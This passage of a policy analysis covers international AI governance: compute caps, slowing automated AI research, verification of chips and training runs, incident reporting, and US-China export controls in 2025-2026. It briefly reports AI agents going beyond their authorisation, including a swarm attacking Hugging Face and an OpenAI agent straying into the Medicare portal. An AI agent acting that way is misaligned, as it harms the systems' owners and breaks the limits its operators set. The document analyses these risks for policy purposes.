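A cap on computing would not stop AI abilities from improving, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for four years, a developer could do with about 1.2 × 10^22 operations what takes 10^24 today. Their draft agreement therefore also bans research that would lead to stronger general models. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

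Earlier drafts took a similar approach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a ceiling for a single training run. The highest ceiling, 10^27 operations, is a thousand times the lowest. The drafters have little basis for choosing a ceiling, since nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model requires.

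### Limits on the pace of automated research

Some people who build these models want governments to be able to slow their development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they turned to government because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

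In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage if it were more capable. He proposed outside evaluators working inside every leading company, shared standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify their compliance.

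In November Amodei added an outline for a US law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models would take AI to the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

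Other critics object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning that race. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's first essay, and China's Global Times called the essay a Cold War manual, according to Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026). American voters are more receptive. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites a poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, though people who agree with that may not accept Chinese inspectors in Virginia.

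### Limits on release and on conduct

Under Amodei's outline, licensed testers would also examine each leading model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and regulators could block its release or its use inside the company. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a similar arrangement between states, which would keep chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists, much as they guard material for nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall published weights, so a check has to come before release to be useful, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 did.

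There are statements of principle on the conduct of agents, but no comparable treaty draft. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out a cyber attack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. As of early December, governments had not done so.

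Negotiators could build on a voluntary norm, endorsed by UN members in 2015, that states should not intentionally damage one another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations. A treaty could make that norm binding for named targets, such as hospitals and nuclear command systems, and extend it to agents that nobody ordered to attack. A state could promise to stop an agent on its territory as soon as it learns of an attack, preserve the records and name the operator, since it could hardly promise that no agent there will ever misbehave.

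### Deterrence instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage, not a treaty, to restrain the strongest states. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing. Knowing this, no government would make the attempt. The scheme does not require inspectors, but rivals need spies to find out about a project before they can threaten it.

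Writers disagree widely about how likely such attacks are, and Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Patell and Guest explore a different way to avoid war, in which the United States would show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. One option is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. They admit that such promises are hard to believe, because the gains from breaking one could far exceed any penalty and a later president may not share the intentions of the one who made it.

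Deterrence is poorly suited to agents because a fleet running on a few rented servers gives a rival little to bomb, and the people who rented the servers may have no connection with the government being threatened. Deterrence also makes accidents more dangerous. If an American agent wandered into a Chinese training centre as OpenAI's wandered into the Medicare portal, Chinese officials who had been told to expect sabotage would have good reason to think the intrusion was deliberate.

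### Counting chips and checking what they do

Inspectors checking a treaty on training would begin at the factories of TSMC and of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. They could record each new chip there and follow it through packaging and transport until someone installs it at a monitored site. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners but identified the sites of only 15% of them.

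Satellite images help to find large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that sorted satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or even 100,000, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

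Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but not nearer. In 2025 Nvidia built optional software on roughly this principle to help willing customers keep track of their chips. It is much harder to catch an owner who has months to extract the key.

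Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. Training makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, so meters on the network cables and power supply can help distinguish training from running a finished model. To let inspectors check a declared training run, the developer would save copies of the weights at intervals, together with the data used in between. The chips would log short fingerprints of the weights in their memory. An inspector would then pick some intervals at random, repeat the training and see whether the results match.

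Repeating 1% of a 90-day run on 32,000 chips would occupy 1,000 chips for about 29 days. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, an inspector who tested 100 random ones would have a 0.6% chance of missing every false one (0.95^100). Researchers have tried parts of this method on small language models. Nobody has used it on a leading model whose owner wanted to cheat, and it cannot detect a run on undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips.

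### Inspectors, reports and identifiers

Meters cannot show whether a company is using a new model for research during a waiting period, because the model runs the same way whatever its task. Someone has to read the company's internal records. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee, like officials who work inside large banks. They could see what training is under way, talk to staff and report incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that outsiders can reconstruct what agents did if the developer opens its records. In both cases, however, the company invited the outsiders. A treaty would require inspectors the company did not choose, and Beijing is unlikely to accept an American non-profit's assurance about an American company.

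Reporting incidents is cheaper and requires less trust. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked more than 20 specialists to rank ways of improving AI security. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance, and a system of permissions for agents ranked third. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI testing or monitoring, but these companies would profit less obviously from incident sharing than from some of the paper's other recommendations. There is also a good precedent in the convention that governments adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, which obliges a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident whose radiation may cross borders.

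A state could still conceal an incident, as it could a reactor accident. Victims provide a partial check because they have records of the intrusion. An international office that received reports from both victims and developers could match them by time and method, and ask a developer why it had not reported an intrusion that a victim had reported.

Identifiers for agents would make that matching faster. The operator registers a public key, and the agent signs each request to a website with the corresponding private key. The website checks the signature and looks up the operator. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025, so the basic technique works for operators who cooperate. To make it useful for a treaty, governments would have to agree who keeps the register and how a foreign victim can consult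 it.

| Means of checking | Shown in practice | Only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Tracing most chips to an owner; finding undisguised sites above 10 megawatts | A complete register; reliable detection of small or hidden sites |
| Checking what a data centre computes | Repeating parts of small training runs | Monitoring a rival's data centre against deliberate cheating |
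| Inspectors inside companies | Evaluators whom the developer invites | Foreign inspectors with a right of entry |
| Incident reports | Voluntary disclosures; EU reporting duties | A duty to warn foreign victims; matching of reports across borders |
| Agent identifiers | Signed web requests from some commercial agents | A register that rival states accept |

### Why agents are harder to check than training

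MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s, the strictest in any of these proposals, shows how much less computing power agents need than training does. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 chips perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second. To reach the draft's ban on training they would need:

10^24 / (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

On the earlier estimate of 25 agents per chip, the same 16 chips could run 400 agents at once, today.

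Closer monitoring of the hardware would not show inspectors whether a user wants to repair a flaw or exploit it, because an agent uses the chips in the same way for both. Reading the agents' instructions would reveal more, but it would also expose every customer's private work, and it might not have caught the GTG-1002 operators, whose tasks each looked harmless on their own.

Scher and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They want to stop training before dangerous systems exist, because governments would also have to control the use of any finished model that could cause a catastrophe, which is more intrusive. For hacking, it is partly too late, because a ban on new training would leave every downloaded copy of Kimi K3 working. The ban would still prevent stronger successors, which is a good reason to consider it, but it would not have stopped the campaigns that Anthropic disrupted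 this year.

### Nuclear and biological precedents

Nuclear inspection is a fairly good model for limits on training. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for nuclear material by adding what entered a plant, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with what they find there. The Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb. An inspectorate could account for chips the same way, but its initial count would be incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, enough for some 30 training runs of 32,000 chips each.

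The nuclear system also failed at first in a way that a chip treaty might. In the 1980s, inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared while Iraq pursued a bomb at others. After the Gulf War exposed the programme, governments drew up a protocol in 1997 that lets inspectors go beyond declared sites and take environmental samples. These samples can reveal uranium enrichment because it leaves detectable particles, but a training run leaves no similar trace. Model weights, unlike plutonium, can also be copied without limit once stolen.

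Another weakness of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model is that it lets the United States and China keep their weapons and does not oblige them to accept inspection, yet they are the two countries an AI treaty would most need to inspect. The treaties between Washington and Moscow are closer models. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci says Amodei cites the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. In 1972, those talks produced limits on missile launchers but not on warheads; satellites could count only the launchers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. Rivals can therefore accept permanent inspectors if both sides get the same access and the inspectors look at something specific.

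Agents have more in common with biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing and stockpiling them but created no inspectorate. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so whether a country is in breach depends largely on its purpose. The Soviet Union joined and then ran an enormous secret programme. Anthrax escaped from one of its sites in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Talks on inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

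A ban on possessing hacking agents would probably fare no better. A ban on certain attacks has a better chance, because an attack leaves a victim with evidence. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, and the UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, as happened in Syria in 2013. A similar team could examine a hacked hospital's records. It would often establish what the agent did without learning who ran it, as Hugging Face did at first, but under the rule sketched above it would have a claim on any state whose data centres the attack had passed through.

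### Secrecy, cheating and power

Governments will worry that inspectors with access to a data centre might learn chip designs, customers' data or military plans. Scher and colleagues list such leaks among the drawbacks of their agreement. Supporters answer that inspectors can compare fingerprints of a model's weights without seeing the weights themselves. That may satisfy a company, but an army will hesitate to let a rival's inspectors near its servers at all. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is probably the hardest question.

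Cheating is a more serious objection because a strict agreement increases the reward for it. If everyone else stops, even a modest secret project can take the lead. Defenders of a treaty reply that a hidden run on 32,000 chips needs power, supplies and staff for months, and that several imperfect checks are more likely to find it than one. Three independent methods that each have a 50% chance of finding a site would together find it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5^3). The methods are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a state that hides a site well from satellites will usually also falsify its electricity records.

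A state could also break the agreement openly. MIRI's draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current models, so a government could expel the inspectors and begin training at once. The other parties would start with sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. A treaty on training would therefore ultimately depend on much the same threats as the deterrence scheme, although its inspectors would give earlier and more reliable warning than spies.

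The draft would also give a few governments a great deal of power. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement, and reluctant countries could face sanctions. States that now depend on foreign models would lose the option of training strong ones of their own. Governments would also gain reasons to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because between one and ten people might then control superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon.

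An agreement that covered only incident reports and the conduct of agents would avoid most of these objections. It would not require a census of chips or a ban on research, and a state would gain little by hiding an accident that the victim's records are likely to reveal. Dependent states could join on equal terms, since their hospitals and ministries would hold much of the evidence. The agreement would not slow the development of stronger models, so it would not satisfy MIRI or the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier".

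## Whether export controls help or hinder an agreement

Any agreement on AI agents would need Washington and Beijing to accept limits together while each restricts what the other can buy. Supporters of export controls think these restrictions make a deal easier because they give the leading state something to bargain with, keep the technology among a few suppliers so that only those few have to agree, and provide a way to enforce the deal on countries that stay outside it. Critics think controls convince the rival that the aim is to hold it back, push it to build its own supply, and lead allies to distrust the supplier.

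### Controls as something to trade

An export control is useful in a bargain only if the rival wants the item and cannot soon get it elsewhere. The controlling state must also be willing to sell, and the rival must believe that sales will continue after it makes its concession.

The United States and China have traded concessions on export controls before. In late May 2025, the US Commerce Department told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped the requirement in early July, after China agreed to approve more exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. That September, Commerce issued the "affiliates rule", which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm in which they held a stake of 50% or more. China broadened its rare earth controls in October. After talks in Kuala Lumpur and a meeting between Trump and Xi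 in Busan, South Korea, the two governments suspended both measures for a year. China Daily's *Export control* (2025) reports that China's commerce ministry called the American suspension an important step in carrying out the Kuala Lumpur consensus.

Both governments will therefore give up a control, but so far only in return for the easing of another control or a trade concession. There is no public case of Washington relaxing a chip rule in return for a Chinese promise about AI. Controls also give the other side a reason to create its own bargaining tools. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers need, and it suspended the ban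 as part of the 2025 truce.

American officials say they will not trade chips for progress on AI safety. In September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the AI talks, according to Khaama Press' *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Officials repeated the point in November, but Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security expected the Chinese to bring up the controls anyway. He told the Los Angeles Times that the controls were "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" (*A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, 2026).

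President Trump has been less consistent. On 20 November he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That week he also suggested China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If Beijing expects to be offered the chips anyway, it has less reason to make a concession on AI to get them.

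The chips that Washington will sell may not give it much leverage in negotiations either. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s, the best chip it is allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. Nvidia had just stopped shipping that family of chips to China even though the Commerce Department had licensed sales to some customers, according to Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026). Chinese companies still want the best American chips, as their rentals abroad show, but Washington refuses to sell them those.

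### Few suppliers, and a rival that builds its own

Export controls could help an agreement if they keep the number of suppliers small, because few suppliers can agree more easily than many. If each supplier had an independent 90% chance of accepting a rule, two would both accept it 81% of the time (0.9^2), but ten would all accept it only 35% of the time (0.9^10). These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence one another. A small number of suppliers helps only if they control something that dangerous agents need.

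Both conditions hold fairly well for the best chips, which only a handful of companies can make, and for the strongest new models, since American and Chinese developers produced all the top-ranked ones. But this is probably mainly because such chips and models are extremely expensive and difficult to make, which would be true even without export controls. The argument fails for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because anyone with copies can supply them to others.

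Controls may also create another chip supplier by giving the rival a reason to make its own. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reports that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, could process about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September, 10% more than a year earlier. That figure includes all kinds of chips, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. A Chinese analyst makes the more relevant claim that processors from Huawei and Cambricon can already handle many of the jobs involved in running finished models. Another Chinese analyst says the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, remain a bottleneck. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in showing that controls fail. However, Bessent also says that China is building its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind.

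China already had this ambition in 2014, when it set up a national fund for its chip industry, eight years before the American restrictions began. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* counters Nvidia's argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent by pointing out that China invested heavily in its own industry even while it relied on American chips. But the controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, and the halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up that change.

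The leverage the United States gets from chip export controls is likely to shrink, and sooner for running agents than for training models. Chinese chips can be good enough to run a finished model well before they can compete in training a leading one. A government that wanted to trade chips for limits on agents would therefore do better to offer the trade soon.

### How Beijing understands the controls

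Critics of the controls also argue that a rival that believes it is being held back will treat proposed safety limits as another way to hold it back. Chinese officials do describe the controls as an attempt to hold China back. On 17 November foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the new American rule on rented computing power was meant to "go after China's high-tech industry", according to Rediff's *Ahead of Trump visit, China slams US curbs on chips*. Officials would have reason to say this even if they did not believe it, because the complaint might win them better terms.

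However, American statements make the complaint credible. Trump told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes Bessent saying the best protection against foreign AI is for American laboratories "to maintain their substantial lead". Bessent presents the lead as a safety measure, since the strongest models can help defend against attacks by weaker ones. A Chinese official would find it hard to distinguish that policy from containment, because both require China to stay behind.

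In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. One inducement he suggests for making a rival content with the status quo is a technology-sharing agreement, which would mean relaxing some controls.

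A government's promise of restraint is hard to believe when its aims may change, a problem Patell and Guest call "type shift". The American government relaxed its chip rules in January 2026 and tightened them in November, after the treasury secretary won a dispute with the commerce secretary. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether a promise from one side of that dispute would hold if the other side won.

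Even if China felt held back, it might want some limits, depending on how they worked. A cap of 10^26 operations per training run would let China use about five times as much computing as in its largest runs so far, but it would stop the United States from training larger models, because the largest American runs have probably already passed the cap. Barring each country from exceeding its own largest run to date would instead preserve the American lead. Chip controls might make the 10^26 cap more attractive to China, because they make it harder to catch up in any other way.

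### The autumn of 2026

Both governments introduced new controls within two months of agreeing to talk about AI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September | Washington and Beijing announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
| 16 October | China publishes its draft controls on AI technologies |
| Early November | China extends its suspension of the October 2025 rare earth controls to 10 January |
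| 16 November | The United States issues its rule on rented computing power |
| 17 November | China threatens countermeasures |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, and the American rule takes effect |
| 20 November | Trump says he and Xi agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, without details |
| 24 November | China extends its suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January |

The sequence shows that talks and new controls can coexist, at least when the talks require little of either side. Beijing had condemned an earlier American move, on 31 May, to stop the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. It still agreed to the dialogue in September. In November it said the new rule departed from the two leaders' consensus, Global Times reported, but it went ahead with the summit and renewed the minerals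 suspension five days later.

That restraint may not last. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, notes in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the extension lasts only two months, roughly until the tariff truce expires. China's general licence requirements and its ban on exports to the US military remain in force. Since the Busan truce, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has also announced countermeasures against actions by the US communications regulator and the Department of Homeland Security.

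Several explanations of the sequence are plausible but unproven. Chip controls may have helped bring China to the AI talks, but China also wanted lower tariffs. If the exchange between officials planned for November did not take place, that month's rule may have discouraged it. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* had warned that the dispute might affect it. China's mild response may also reflect its view of American politics. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says Beijing knows that divisions within the administration produced the rule, so it has an incentive to protect its relationship with Trump.

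The evidence suggests that domestic causes, not China's October draft, led to the American rule. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bessent had pushed for such a rule for months, Trump's courtship of Xi had slowed it down, and the scandal at Nvidia helped Bessent prevail. This account suggests that diplomacy delayed the rule, and is weaker evidence that the rule shaped diplomacy.

### Preserving a lead and stopping spread

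Some export controls are meant to preserve a lead over a particular rival, so they cover whatever would help it catch up, including ordinary commercial technology. Beijing has no reason to help enforce American controls of this kind. But it could join the United States in controls meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading to anyone who might misuse it, such as those that keep hacking tools from criminals.

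Lead-preserving controls and controls on spread also play different roles in a bargain. Washington can trade away some of its lead for a concession it values more. If it traded away a restriction on tools for attacking hospitals, it would create the danger the restriction was meant to prevent. The argument for using controls as bargaining tools therefore applies mainly to lead-preserving controls, while the argument for using them to enforce an agreement applies mainly to controls on spread.

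| Measure of 2026 | Main aim, judging by its terms | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| US conditions on H200 sales (January) | Preserve a lead, by limiting the number and quality of chips China gets | It loosened an earlier, stricter policy |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Stop spread of hacking ability | It covered every foreigner and no Americans |
| US rule on rented computing power (November) | Preserve a lead, by limiting training | It also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea |
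| China's draft entries on large models (October) | Preserve a lead, by protecting valuable technology | The ministry also cites misuse |
| China's draft entries on hacking (October) | Stop spread of attack tools | They also cover methods that defenders use |
| China's draft entries on agents (October) | Mixed | Most thresholds measure general ability, not danger |

ChinaTalk sorts the controls in the Chinese draft similarly. It classifies those on large models and chip design as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on hacking and sensitive training data as mainly protecting the state. It places controls on agents in between.

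The categories overlap in practice. If chip controls make the next Chinese open-weight model weaker, criminals who download it will also have a weaker tool. But China still could not share the American rule, because it singles out Chinese companies and leaves American ones free to train stronger models.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The best precedent for enforcing an agreement through export controls is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and published common guidelines in 1978. The group now has 48 member governments, including China, which joined in 2004.

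The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps a "trigger list" of nuclear items that members should export only if the buyer accepts international inspections. Since 1992, most buyers have had to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, not only the imported equipment. Members also tell one another when they refuse to sell dual-use goods for fear of weapons use, so that another supplier does not unknowingly make the sale. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own licences.

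The group's early history is some of the best evidence that rivals can cooperate while one uses export controls to preserve its lead over the other. While American and Soviet officials were agreeing on nuclear exports, the United States and its allies were keeping advanced computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc through a separate body, CoCom. The Soviet Union cooperated because it also feared more countries getting nuclear weapons. But it gave up little, since the guidelines restricted other countries and left both superpowers' weapons alone. The United States and China would have to give up much more to limit training runs, because the limit would apply to their own.

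A similar group could work for chips. The countries that make the best chips, memory and manufacturing equipment could agree to sell only to data centres that accept monitoring. A country outside the agreement would have to accept the conditions or build its own supply chain. The group could do very little about model weights or scaffolds, because they are files that people can keep using without further shipments.

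Another difficulty is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was in place before the nuclear suppliers organised. By 1975 many states had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the suppliers could claim to be enforcing a rule that others had accepted. No such rule exists for AI, so if the chip suppliers organised now, they would be imposing their own preferences, and the states that depend on them would have good reason to resent it.

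Suppliers also make exceptions for countries they favor. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China built more reactors in Pakistan, which was also outside the treaty, and argued that an older agreement covered them. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bypassed the suppliers, selling enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea and having some of the parts made in Malaysia.

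A chip group would depend especially on South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, so it matters whether American controls have reduced their trust in the United States. In August 2025, Commerce withdrew standing authorisations from Samsung and SK Hynix for their plants in China, according to MOFCOM, which condemned the move. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the November 2026 rule. Their compliance shows that Washington has power over these companies, but not whether their governments would willingly join a permanent group. Beijing would probably oppose giving Taiwan a seat in an international body, yet Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best AI chips.

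### Proposals for joint controls

In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so similar that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. The cartel would instead require military systems to carry features that distinguish them from civilian ones, such as verifiable watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Kreps and colleagues report that companies that joined could gain government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets.

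A state planning a covert attack would remove such marks, just as it would remove identifiers for agents. The leading companies could also use the standards to keep out smaller competitors. Distinct hardware is a particularly poor fit for agents, since the same rented chips can run an agent for a bank and, later the same day, one for an army.

A joint American and Chinese proposal concerns the use of AI rather than its sale. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes recommendations by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, participants in a long-running dialogue between experts from the two countries. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid autonomous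 attacks on nuclear command and protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

These limits could be paired with matching export controls. Each government could license the sale of unpublished tools built to run break-ins, or to rewrite malware until security products miss it, only to vetted defenders. Each could also tell the other when it refused a buyer, as nuclear suppliers do. Neither would have to inspect the other's data centres. Negotiators could take some wording from China's draft entries on hacking and from the intrusion-software controls that the United States already applies. Officials on both sides have also named non-state attackers as a shared concern.

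Open-weight models are the largest obstacle to matching controls. A control list that left them out would miss the easiest way for a criminal to gain hacking ability. If the list included them, China would have to restrict the models that have won its developers users around the world, while American companies that sell access to closed models would lose little. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, such as chips. In its current draft, however, China promises quick approval for open-sourcing.

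State hacking is another obstacle to an agreement. The United States and China both want offensive tools for their own agencies, and each would exempt those agencies from its controls. If both countries adopted matching export controls, they could therefore reduce sales to criminals and smaller states without becoming safer from each other. The United States might also suspect China of secretly supplying favoured hacking groups, and China might suspect American contractors of doing the same. Neither could easily prove it, because a software sale leaves no shipment to inspect.

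The two governments would also disagree about what is fair. MOFCOM accuses Washington of a "double standard", pointing out that the American control list has more than 3,000 items and China's dual-use list about 900. The comparison is weak, because one entry can cover a single chemical or a whole class of computers. But the complaint suggests that Beijing would want to negotiate over existing American controls before adopting new ones jointly.

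GZERO Media expects Congress to add further chip controls to the annual defence bill, which will probably come to a vote in December. If Congress writes the controls into law, Chinese officials may be more convinced that they will last, but a president will have less freedom to trade them away in an agreement.
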